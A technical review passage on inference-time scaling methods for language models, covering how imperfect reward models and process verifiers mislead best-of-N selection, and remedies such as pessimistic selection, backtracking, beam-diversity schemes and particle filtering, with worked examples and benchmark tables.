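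Heavy tails alone can therefore cancel the benefit of selection, but they can't make selection worse than picking at random. The drop from 60% to 8% in the constructed example requires the verifier's errors to depend on whether a solution is correct. Gaussian noise can also cause such a drop if it has a wider spread for wrong solutions than for right ones, because the very highest scores then come mostly from wrong solutions.

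Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models, neither of which was a PRM. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a normal curve. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the researchers think the errors are probably not independent of quality. A PRM whose scores run from 0 to 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, so systematic errors are the more likely cause when a PRM's accuracy falls. The repetitive and very short solutions that Snell and colleagues found among their PRM's top choices are examples of systematic errors.

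*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods. That can't be true of every verifier, since accuracy never falls when the verifier is perfect or when its scores have equal Gaussian noise. A fall is better treated as a risk that depends on the verifier's highest scores.

### Scaling curves for over-optimisation

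Much of this research builds on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used one reward model, called the gold model, as a stand-in for the truth, and selected answers or trained the generator to score well on a second, imperfect reward model. They plotted the gold score against how far the chosen answers had moved from the original generator's distribution. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

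The gold score at first rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, then peaks and declines. The coefficients of the curve change smoothly with the size of the imperfect model, so results from small models help predict those of larger ones. A larger generator started with a better score and gained less from selection, but its score peaked at a similar divergence.

For best-of-N, the divergence grows only as the logarithm of N when N is large. Squaring the number of solutions roughly doubles it, so a decline can spread over a very wide range of pool sizes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that this slow growth protects best-of-N from the most severe failures that heavy-tailed rewards can cause in training. The peak should also depend on how much data the imperfect model was trained on, and *Revisiting scaling laws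 for reward optimization* (2026) examines how to set the limit on divergence based on that amount.

### Selecting without chasing the highest score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain mathematically why best-of-N can get worse and how another selection rule avoids it. Their analysis uses two quantities. The first, C, measures how much more often an ideal selector would return good solutions than the generator writes them. If the generator is right with probability p and the ideal selector returns a random correct solution, C is 1/p. (Huang and colleagues call C coverage, but it is a different quantity from pass@N.) The second, ε, is the verifier's root-mean-square error over the generator's solutions. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the loss compared with the ideal selector is at most:

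- C/N + ε√N

The first term falls as N grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good solution. The second term rises because best-of-N can return a given solution up to N times as often as the generator produces it. When N is large, an error that affects 1% of the generator's solutions can therefore affect most of the returned ones.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1.03 for 10 solutions, 0.20 for 100, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1.00 for 10,000. These are upper limits on the loss, not predictions, and with equal Gaussian noise the loss would keep shrinking as N grows. But Huang and colleagues construct problems on which best-of-N loses about ε√N, so no proof could remove that term from the bound in general.

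Best-of-N has only one setting, N, which controls both how many solutions the program examines and how strongly it favours high scores. The researchers' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two with a second setting, β:

1. The program draws N solutions and scores them.
2. It finds a cutoff λ such that the average of max(0, score − λ) over the pool equals β.
3. It goes through the solutions and accepts each with probability (score − λ)/(1 − λ), or 0 if the score is below λ.
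4. It returns the first solution it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw.

In the constructed example, suppose the overrated solutions score 1.0, the correct ones 0.9 and the ordinary errors 0.2. For β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.74. The program accepts every overrated solution it meets, but only 1% of draws are overrated. It accepts 62% of the correct ones, which make up 60% of draws, so correct solutions win by a wide margin. For a large N, the method returns:

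| β | Correct | Ordinary error | Overrated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.6% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 0% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 88.5% | 0% | 11.5% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Drawing more solutions doesn't change these figures, but it lowers best-of-N's accuracy to 8% at 256 solutions. If β is too small, the method favours the highest-scoring solutions, just as best-of-N does. The theoretically recommended β is about ε/√C, which is 0.14 in this example and gives 98% accuracy. That limits the loss to about ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a much smaller loss. In practice nobody knows ε or C exactly, so a developer has to tune β on problems with known answers.

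Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using several generators and four reward models that score finished answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single attempt with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, when best-of-N chose from 8,192 solutions. The reward models run from the smallest, OASST (1.4B parameters), to the largest, ARMO-RM (7B).

| Test set and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
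|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| GSM8K, pessimistic | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| MATH, best-of-N | +3.3 | +15.4 | +41.7 | +21.7 |
| MATH, pessimistic | +3.4 | +18.4 | +41.5 | +26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, where best-of-N made the generator's results worse and the pessimistic method prevented the loss. Most of the other differences are within the margins of error. The comparison also gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because the researchers chose its best β but kept best-of-N at 8,192 solutions. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal when answers are simply right or wrong. So the pessimistic method's main practical advantage is that a developer can set a large N without risking a steep fall in accuracy.

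Other methods also make selection more cautious. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) estimates the reward model's uncertainty about each answer and subtracts it from that answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring one. This should help if overrated solutions look unusual, but not if the verifier overrates a familiar type of mistake and the estimated uncertainty is low. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds how strongly selection can favour high scores before the true reward starts to fall.

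## How small scoring errors add up over long solutions

A verifier's errors favour wrong solutions in large pools, and they can also build up as a solution gets longer, because a stepwise method relies on the verifier at every step.

### What exact scores would make possible

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a toy problem. A generator writes a solution one letter at a time, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability, and the solution is correct if it contains no *c*. A 100-letter solution is correct with probability (2/3)¹⁰⁰, so sampling complete solutions and rejecting the wrong ones takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

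With an exact value function, the program can instead choose each next step with a probability proportional to:

- generator's probability of the step × value after the step

The value after a c is 0, so the program never chooses c. It needs about 1.5 draws per letter, or 150 for the whole solution. In this example, the number of draws per letter stays the same as solutions get longer if the program guides each step, but the total grows exponentially if it only rejects finished solutions.

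The procedure also samples faithfully, which means that right solutions come up in the same proportions as when the generator writes them unaided. To see why, let V(t) be the value after t steps and A(t) the average value after one more step, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The procedure writes a given solution of T steps with probability:

- generator's probability of the solution × V(1)/A(0) × V(2)/A(1) × … × V(T)/A(T − 1)

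If the values are exact, V(t) equals A(t), because the chance of success now is the average of the chances one step later. Everything then cancels except V(T)/V(0). V(T) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and V(0) is the generator's overall success rate, so wrong solutions never appear and every correct one becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/V(0).

### A 10% error at every step

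Suppose the verifier overrates by 10% every partial solution that ends in *a* and scores all others exactly. At each step, *a* has weight 1.1 and *b* has weight 1, so the program chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

The number of extra a's grows in proportion to the length T, but the natural spread in the number of a's (its standard deviation) grows only as √T/2. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance from a faithful sample, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two procedures give to the same set of solutions.

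| Letters | Extra a's | Natural spread | Distance from a faithful sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 98% |

A string of 100 a's scores only 10% too high, the same error as after a single a, but the program produces it about 105 times as often as it should. The terms in the product no longer cancel, because the score after an a is 1.1 times the true value while the average score one step later is only 1.05 times the true value. Each extra a therefore leaves a factor of about 1.05 in the product.

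Inaccurate scores do less damage if they are consistent, with V(t) equal to A(t) throughout. The terms then cancel, and the error doesn't grow with length. But ordinary regression training doesn't guarantee consistency. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this is why value functions that are consistent by construction seemed to guide individual steps better in earlier work.

Any string with a c scores 0, so every solution the program writes in this example is still correct. The error only changes which correct solutions it writes.

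### A score that arrives one step late

In another example, the generator chooses a 0 or a 1 at random at each step. The reward favours 1s, so a faithful sample would contain about 73% of them. The verifier's scores are all within a factor of two of the true values, but they are one step behind, so each partial solution gets the value it had before its latest step. Both possible next steps therefore get the same score, and the program chooses each half the time, as it would without a verifier.

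A real verifier may lag in this way when a step's fault becomes obvious only from later steps. Zhang and colleagues' GPRM, for instance, guided search much better when it was given the later steps. A late score still contains useful information, but a program that can only add steps can't use it to remove the faulty one.

### Deleting steps as well as adding them

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is VGB, or value-guided sampling with backtracking, a random walk that sometimes deletes its latest step.

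1. The program starts with an empty solution.
2. It gives the deletion of the latest step a weight equal to the current score.
3. It gives each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability of that step times the score after it.
4. It makes one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. It repeats from 2 until the solution is complete.

Later scores can help correct an earlier choice. Suppose a faulty step scores 0.60 because the verifier hasn't yet detected the fault, but every possible next step scores 0.10. Deletion has a weight of 0.60 and the additions have a total weight of 0.10, so the program deletes the faulty step with probability 86%. If the step were sound and the next steps scored 0.80, the probability of deletion would be only 43%.

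Backtracking also corrects the 10% error in the letter example. Overrating a step makes the program more likely to add it, but also more likely to delete it afterward. The program deletes a newly added "a" 51% of the time and a newly added "b" 49% of the time. Over a long run, these effects balance exactly, and the time spent at each complete solution depends only on the generator's probability and the final score. If the program can check final answers exactly, errors in the intermediate scores affect how long the walk takes but not the distribution it eventually reaches.

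Even with perfect scores, the walk is slow because deletion has the same weight as all the additions combined. About half the moves are therefore deletions, and reaching length T takes on the order of T² moves. A 100-step solution takes roughly 10,000 moves instead of 100. In practice, Rohatgi and colleagues stop at the first complete solution, which saves time but can bias the sample.

The method generalises Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum's 1989 walk, which samples solutions to constraint problems using approximate solution counts. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the method to language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

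The strongest guarantee for VGB requires every intermediate score to be within a constant factor of the true value. A weaker guarantee requires the scores to be accurate on average over a representative sample of correct solutions. Training usually reduces average error over the generator's own samples, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this is not enough. When correct solutions are rare, a verifier can be badly wrong about all of them and still have a tiny average error.

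### Tests on brackets, code and synthetic problems

In the clearest test, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on balanced strings of mostly square brackets, then asked it to complete an unusual opening made only of round ones. They drew 3,000 completions with each method, each 17 symbols long.

| Method | Right completions | Different right completions | Average step count |
|---|---|---|---|
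| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Stepwise guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best-of-8 at each symbol | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. VGB uses more computation relative to best-of-8 than the step counts suggest, because each step of the walk scores all eight possible next symbols, while each step of best-of-8 scores one candidate.

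Backtracking worked well here partly because the verifier detected mistakes quickly. In an analysis of one opening, stepwise guidance often went wrong at the fourth, fifth, sixth or eighth symbol, and the average score dropped quickly afterwards.

In a synthetic parity problem, solutions consisted of blocks of four or five binary digits, and the last digit of each block showed whether the sum of the others was even or odd. A correct solution needed an even sum in every block. During ordinary training, the verifier learned to read the last digit long before it learned to compute the sum, so it usually detected a mistake one digit late. If stepwise guidance guesses correctly half the time in each block, it gets through ten blocks only once in 1,024 attempts on average. VGB found correct solutions in less wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with length.

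The benefit was smaller on a programming task, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, wrote test cases for a function that adds an item to a list. VGB matched the list lengths in a faithful sample better than stepwise guidance did, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2, but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of item or the variety of tests. VGB was more accurate than stepwise guidance when the verifier used an average of the model's internal representations of all the tokens so far, but not when the verifier used only the latest token's representation.

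The same model also wrote sentences without the letter "e". Blocking each forbidden token as it came up led to misspellings such as "hamburgars", and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, rated VGB's sentences more coherent. These tasks are all short, with at most 50 steps, and none involves the mathematical reasoning that developers usually train PRMs to score.

### How consistent the scores have to be

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) study how much the scores may disagree from one step to the next. They measure this with the Bellman error ε, the smallest number for which V(t) and A(t) never differ by more than a factor of 1 + ε. The error is 0 for an exact value function and 0.05 in the letter example.

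For stepwise guidance that follows a single path, the distance from a faithful sample is at most 2Tε. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 10% over 100 steps with this bound would require a Bellman error of at most 0.0005. The bound can be very pessimistic. In the example above, it gives no guarantee for 100 letters, although the actual distance is 19%.

Resampling methods can reduce the error with more computation. They keep many partial solutions and, after each step, randomly copy some and drop others according to their scores. Suppose that the final scores are exact and that no score changes by more than a factor of L in one step. Zhu and Lu prove that the following number of partial solutions is enough for a distance of δ:

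- N = L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

The table shows the factor that contains ε, first with a fixed error and then with an error that shrinks as solutions get longer.

| Steps T | Factor for ε = 0.05 | Factor for ε = 1/T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 172 |
| 100 | 4 trillion | 369 |
| 1,000 | about 10¹²⁷ | 400 |

With ε = 1/T, the factor never exceeds about 403 and the total work grows as T², whereas with a fixed ε, the work given by the formula grows exponentially with T.

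Zhu and Lu show that if the Bellman error stays fixed as solutions get longer, some problems require exponentially growing work from any method that learns about them only by sampling next steps and reading scores. A more consistent verifier slows this growth, but the error has to shrink with length to stop it. The upper and lower bounds both grow exponentially, but at very different rates. For ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, the exponential factor is about 26 in the lower bound and 4 trillion in the upper bound.

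In the letter example, VGB needs only about T² moves even though the Bellman error is 0.05 at every length, because the scores are never more than 10% from the true values. This is consistent with the lower bound, which comes from problems where errors compound across steps. A Bellman error of 0.05 allows them to compound to a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, over 100 steps. With ε = 1/T, the compounded error always stays below a factor of 2.72.

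Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a guarantee for resampling that requires the scores to be accurate only on average over a faithful sample. With enough processors, resampling takes time proportional to T, whereas VGB takes at least T² because it makes its moves one after another. But plain resampling needs about √T partial solutions even with perfect scores. With imperfect scores, any method that chooses which partial solutions to keep without using later scores needs more of them as length grows, although the proven minimum grows very slowly. Their general guarantee also requires too many partial solutions to serve as a practical recommendation, about 1.5 million for 100 letters and a distance of 10%.

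T is the number of steps the verifier scores, so a developer can reduce it by scoring longer pieces of text. With ten-letter blocks, the program in the letter example makes 10 guided choices instead of 100, and the drift falls from 2.4 extra a's to 0.24. But only 1.7% of the blocks it draws contain no c, so it needs about 58 draws per block, or 5,800 letters in total instead of 150.

### A faithful sample or one correct answer

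These guarantees concern faithful samples of correct solutions, but most users want one correct answer, which can be much easier to get. If the values are exact and every answer is either correct or incorrect, a program can check every possible next step and take the one with the highest value. The current value is an average over the possible next steps, so at least one of them is as good. The value therefore never falls, and the program reaches a correct answer on any problem the generator can solve. It may write the same solution every time, which is far from a faithful sample, but this doesn't matter to a user who wants only one correct answer.

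The bracket test shows a similar trade-off with a learned verifier. Best-of-8 at each symbol was more accurate than VGB and took fewer steps, but its correct completions included only 18 different strings. It would suit someone who needs one valid string, but not someone who needs varied test cases.

Golowich and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems can move in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. They ran resampling on ten MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and varied how sharply its scores separated good partial solutions from bad ones. Scores further from those needed for faithful sampling often gave higher accuracy. The researchers suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong partial solutions but also remove some kinds of right ones. They conclude that a better theory would be based on the goal of reaching some of the right solutions instead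 of reproducing them all in proportion.

Sampling can still beat searching for the highest score when rewards are graded. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, one opening guarantees a tiny reward, while the other usually leads to no reward but occasionally to the full reward. The safe opening's average reward is twice the other's, so beam search with exact values keeps only the safe opening unless its beam is extremely wide. Sampling in proportion to reward gets the full reward at least a third of the time.

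Accumulating scoring errors also matter when only one answer is needed, if the errors let wrong steps through. If each step has a 1% chance of an undetected mistake that ruins the solution, only about 37% of 100-step solutions avoid one. Backtracking can recover some of the rest if later scores reveal the mistake. Keeping several partial solutions can also help if at least one of them avoided it.

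## Keeping different solution paths alive during search

Beam search often loses the protection that several partial solutions give, because within a few steps the survivors come to share the same beginning.

### How a beam collapses

The table follows an invented beam search run that generates 16 candidates per round and keeps the best four, each of which gets four continuations. It traces the survivors back to their first steps, which are labeled A to P.

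| Round | First steps of the four survivors | Distinct first steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| 2 | A, A, B, C | 3 |
| 3 | A, A, A, B | 2 |
| 4 | A, A, A, A | 1 |

From round 5 on, all 16 candidates begin with A. If A uses 10 for a dozen, the PRM may later give every candidate a low score, but the program has already deleted the other 15 first steps. A vote among the finished solutions won't help either, because they share the mistake.

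A beam can collapse onto a single first step even if the verifier doesn't score that step higher than the others. Once every candidate that began with a given first step has been dropped, that step can't return. If the program ignored the scores and kept four of the 16 candidates at random, all four would share one first step 31% of the time after five rounds and 76% after ten. Real scores should speed this up, because continuations of the same partial solution share most of their text and tend to get similar scores.

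Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) reports this collapse in search experiments with small Llama models. When one step got a high score, the whole tree narrowed to the path containing it. As in Snell and colleagues' results, beam search did worse than best-of-N on easier problems, especially at large budgets.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct first steps among the surviving paths, recorded after each round. It can overstate variety because two wordings of the same idea count as two steps.

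A developer can also count the distinct final answers. A low count may be a good sign, because removing wrong solutions also removes their answers. To check, the developer can compare the search's coverage with that of independent samples at the same budget. If the search's coverage is no lower, a search with few distinct answers is mostly discarding wrong paths.

The effective sample size can warn of a collapse during the search, without known answers. If w is the share of the next steps that each partial solution will get, then:

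- effective sample size = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Four partial solutions with equal shares have an effective sample size of 4. If one gets 85% and the others get 5% each, the effective sample size is 1.4.

### Sharing out the next steps

Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), which Hugging Face developed in response to the collapse, limits the competition between paths.

1. The generator writes N first steps, and the program divides them into N/M groups of M.
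2. The program keeps the highest-scoring step in each group.
3. The generator writes M continuations of each survivor, and the program keeps the best one in each group.
4. The program repeats step 3 until the solutions are complete.

With N = 16 and M = 4, four first steps always survive, and a mistake in one of them affects only its own group. But a group that starts badly still uses a quarter of the budget until the search ends.

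*Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced reward balanced search (REBASE), which gives better partial solutions more continuations instead of setting a cutoff.

1. The generator writes N first steps.
2. The PRM scores each partial solution, and the program subtracts any solutions that have just finished from the budget B, which starts at N.
3. A partial solution with score R gets B × exp(R/T) / (sum of exp(R/T) over all partial solutions) continuations, rounded to a whole number.
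4. The program repeats from 2 until the budget reaches 0.

The temperature T sets how strongly the search favours high scores. The search is meant to end with about N finished solutions, so weighted voting has plenty of votes to use.

Particle filtering, a method from statistics, makes the allocation random. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, adapted it to language models.

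1. The generator writes N first steps, and the PRM scores them.
2. The program draws N times from the partial solutions, with replacement, giving each a chance proportional to exp(score).
3. The generator writes one next step for each copy drawn.
4. The program repeats the scoring and drawing until every solution is complete.

The table shows how many continuations each method gives to four partial solutions with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 when the budget is four.

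| Method | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping two | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DVTS, with 0.9 and 0.8 in one group | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| REBASE, T = 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REBASE, T = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| REBASE, T = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Particle filtering, on average | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

DVTS drops the second-best partial solution here only because it is in the same group as the best one. REBASE loses one continuation to rounding at T = 0.2, and at T = 1 it prunes nothing, so it becomes plain sampling for this round.

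Particle filtering treats the four partial solutions almost equally, because a score of 1 makes one only exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely to be drawn as a score of 0. The random draw still removes some of them: the one that scored 0.9 gets no copies 21% of the time, and the one that scored 0.2 gets none 49% of the time. On average 2.68 of the four survive, compared with 2.73 if all the scores were equal, so nearly all of the loss comes from the random draw, not from the differences in score.

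Systematic resampling, which draws more evenly, avoids much of this loss. It gives each partial solution its expected number of copies, rounded up or down. The top two would then always survive, and 3.52 of the four would survive on average.

None of these three methods checks whether two paths express the same idea. *Every Rollout Counts* (2025) proposes DORA, which compares partial solutions using an embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, and then divides the budget among distinct lines of reasoning. If three of four partial solutions factor a quadratic in slightly different words, REBASE gives each of them a share of the budget, while DORA aims not to spend three shares on the same approach.

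### How much budget the remedies save

These comparisons all use MATH500. In each row, the method with the smaller budget matched or beat the other.

| Generator | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Beam search, 4 | Best-of-16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Beam search, 16 | Best-of-256 |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE, 32 (45.0%) | Plain samples, 256 (42.8%) |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE, 32 (46.8%) | Plain samples, 256 (45.5%) |
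| Llemma-34B | REBASE, 32 (49.2%) | Plain samples, 64 (46.7%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Particle filtering, 8 | DVTS, 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Particle filtering, 8 | DVTS, 128 |

The first two rows, from Hugging Face, show that beam search can still be efficient when its beam collapses. DVTS outperformed it at larger budgets.

The REBASE results use weighted voting for both methods. Wu and colleagues estimate that REBASE needed 6 to 7 times less computation with the 7B models but only 1.7 times less with the 34B model. Their totals seem to leave out the 34B verifier, since they work out to about 240 generated tokens per plain solution from a 7B model. Both methods score every solution, so including the verifier would raise both totals but probably wouldn't change the ratios much.

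Puri and colleagues also compared the methods at a fixed budget of 64. With Llama-3.2-1B, best-of-N solved 46.6% of the problems, DVTS 52.8% and particle filtering 59.6%. The differences were smaller with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solved 83.0%, 85.4% and 87.0% respectively. They didn't test beam search or REBASE. In a smaller test on 100 questions, several separate filters with 16 paths each did better overall than one large filter with the same total budget, which suggests separate groups and random resampling work well together.

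Particle filters can collapse too. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, blame the inflated PRM scores that Park and colleagues described, which make the filter commit to a few paths early. Their method, entropic particle filtering, monitors the effective sample size during the first half of a solution. When it falls to half the number of paths or less, the program divides the scores by a temperature before resampling:

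- temperature = (number of paths / effective sample size) × (1 − share of the maximum steps already written)

In the example with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the temperature a quarter of the way through the search is 2.2, which lowers the largest share to 55% and raises the effective sample size from 1.4 to 2.7. But if scores are between 0 and 1, the paper's printed formula for the shares can't produce an effective sample size below 79% of the number of paths, so the correction would never start. The experiments must therefore have used weights that varied more.

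On 128 problems from MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 66.4% with the method and 60.2% with ordinary particle filtering, a gain of eight problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gain was one problem. Runs with larger effective sample sizes were also more accurate, but this doesn't prove that variety caused the accuracy, because easier problems may produce both.

### Scoring again where the verifier is unsure

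*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable a particular PRM score is, which the other remedies for protecting paths do not do. It uses dropout, which switches off a small random part of a network each time the network runs. The PRM's score for the same text then varies between runs, and large variation suggests that the text is unlike the PRM's training data.

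In one of their examples, a PRM gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step. The variance of the wrong step's scores was 0.032, compared with 0.001 for the correct one. Their search uses this information as follows:

1. The PRM scores each partial solution seven times with dropout, and the program calculates the average and the variance.
2. The program calls a partial solution uncertain if its variance is above 0.003. (The paper applies this threshold to the standard deviation, but the value fits its examples only as a variance.)
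3. It calculates an optimistic score for each uncertain partial solution. If this is no more than 0.04 below the best average among the certain ones, the PRM scores that partial solution more times.
4. The program allots continuations by the updated averages, using the REBASE formula with T = 0.2.

At step t, after K scoring passes, the optimistic score is:

- average score + 0.3 × √(2 ln t / K)

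At step 5, with seven passes, the second term is 0.20. Suppose the partial solution that scored 0.9 is certain and the other three are uncertain. The one at 0.8 has an optimistic score of 1.00 and gets more passes, while the one at 0.5 has an optimistic score of only 0.70 and gets no more. The search therefore explores uncertain partial solutions by checking them more often, but higher variance alone doesn't give them more continuations.

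Extra scoring takes fairly little time. On an A100 processor, generating a step took 571 milliseconds and a scoring pass took 32, so seven passes took about 40% as long as generating one step. Song and colleagues count this time in the budget and let the competing methods use it for more candidates.

A second version adds a controller, a small network that adjusts the thresholds, temperatures and budgets during the search. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on MATH training problems. The table below shows their MATH500 results, averaged over five generators with 0.5B to 8B parameters and seven budgets from 4 to 256.

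| Method | Math-Shepherd PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 61.4% | 65.7% |
| Beam search | 57.4% | 68.8% |
| DVTS | 58.5% | 71.0% |
| REBASE | 58.4% | 69.7% |
| DORA | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Uncertainty-aware, fixed rules | 64.9% | 73.7% |
| Uncertainty-aware, with controller | 67.0% | 75.6% |

With the weaker Math-Shepherd PRM, beam search scored four points below best-of-N, and DVTS and REBASE recovered only about one of those points. With the stronger PRM, beam search beat best-of-N, and DVTS and REBASE scored higher still. Switching to the stronger PRM raised DVTS's score by 12.5 points, far more than any change of search method did.

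The low REBASE scores in the first column seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' results, because their verifier was also trained on Math-Shepherd data. The likely explanation is that their generators' solutions were more similar to that data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their Llemma generators on MetaMath, a set of worked problems, and Liu and colleagues note that the Math-Shepherd data came from a model fine-tuned on the same set. Song and colleagues used general-purpose generators, whose solutions were probably less similar to the PRM's training data.

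Removing the uncertainty estimates from the fixed-rule version lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B with the Math-Shepherd PRM, but by only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B with the Qwen PRM. This fits the idea that the estimates help most when the verifier is judging unfamiliar solutions. The controller version averages 73.7% on MATH500 across all 15 pairings of generator and PRM according to the paper's summary, but 72.4% according to its detailed results, which is still 3.6 points ahead of DORA, the best competing method.

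The theoretical case is weaker. Song and colleagues prove that mistakes build up more slowly when the program averages more and more scores, but they assume that the average is correct. That assumption fails if a PRM consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake.

### Fewer paths with better scores

A search can also spend its budget on judging each path better, at the cost of keeping fewer. Three-step lookahead, for example, leaves only 16 paths at a budget of 64. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the generator writes a good next step:

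- chance of keeping a good step = chance that the pool contains one × chance that the verifier then keeps one

| Share of next steps that are good | At least one in 64 | At least one in 16 | Selection must improve by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 15% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 96% | 56% | 1.7 |
| 20% | nearly 100% | 97% | 1.03 |

When 20% of the steps are good, even a small improvement in selection justifies keeping fewer paths. When only 5% are good, lookahead can be worthwhile only if the verifier would keep a good step less than 58% of the time without it. It therefore makes sense to trade paths for better scores when good steps are common and the verifier has trouble recognising them.

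Lookahead has often required too much compute to be practical. Snell and colleagues found this in their tests, and Liu and colleagues left lookahead out of theirs for that reason. Giannone and colleagues got better results for the compute used by looking ahead only one step. The generator writes one further step for each path, and the program multiplies the path's weight by that step's score before resampling, then discards the step. On AIME 2024, this matched entropic particle filtering without lookahead while using a quarter to half as many paths. One-step lookahead at most doubles the text generated per path, so with half as many paths, the total is no greater than without lookahead.

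With the same number of paths, lookahead raised average accuracy on the two AIME sets by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, which is less than one problem out of 30.

### When variety costs accuracy

Protecting weaker paths uses budget that could go to stronger ones. Suppose 30% of first steps are sound and the PRM recognises them perfectly. Sixteen candidates then contain 4.8 sound steps on average, and beam search can usually fill all four places with them. DVTS must keep one step from each group of four, and a group contains no sound step 24% of the time, so on average about one of its four groups starts from an unsound step.

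This drawback matters most when the budget is small. Hugging Face found that beam search did best at small budgets at every difficulty level, while DVTS was ahead on easy and medium problems only at large budgets. On the two easiest levels of MATH, REBASE did about as well as plain sampling, and DORA had little advantage over other methods.

Entropic particle filtering shows a similar pattern on AIME 2024. The paper describes it as more efficient at small budgets, but the reported scores don't show this. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 16.1% on an average weighted towards small budgets, compared with 18.1% for ordinary particle filtering. On an average weighted towards large budgets, both scored about 26%. The two-point deficit is less than one problem, however, and entropic particle filtering led on both averages on AIME 2025.

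Varied paths also need a token limit high enough to let them finish. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 and a limit of 4,000 tokens per solution, entropic filtering scored 18.9% and ordinary filtering 20.0%. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, entropic filtering scored 38.9% and ordinary filtering 26.6%. Entropic filtering gained more because it often continued longer solutions that ordinary filtering dropped early.

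## Guiding agents in web and software tasks

An agent's partial solution includes the state of a website or computer, which the search program may be unable to copy or restore. When the solutions are written, the program can copy a promising partial solution any number of times, because it is only text.

### When each step is an action

At each step, an agent reads an observation, such as a web page or the output of a command, and takes an action, such as clicking a link or editing a file. The environment then changes and returns a new observation.

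Because the environment responds, a verifier can estimate either of two values:

- state value = Pr(the task succeeds, given everything the agent has seen so far)
- action value = Pr(the task succeeds, given everything the agent has seen so far and its next action)

In mathematics, adding a line to a solution has only one possible result, so scoring the line is equivalent to scoring the new partial solution. For an agent, the two scores can differ. Suppose clicking a filter has a 70% chance of opening a useful list, where the agent would then succeed 80% of the time, and a 30% chance of opening an error page, where it would succeed 20% of the time. The action value is 0.62, while the state value after the click is either 0.80 or 0.20. The state value is more informative, but the agent has to click to get it. An action value lets the program reject an action before it has any effect.

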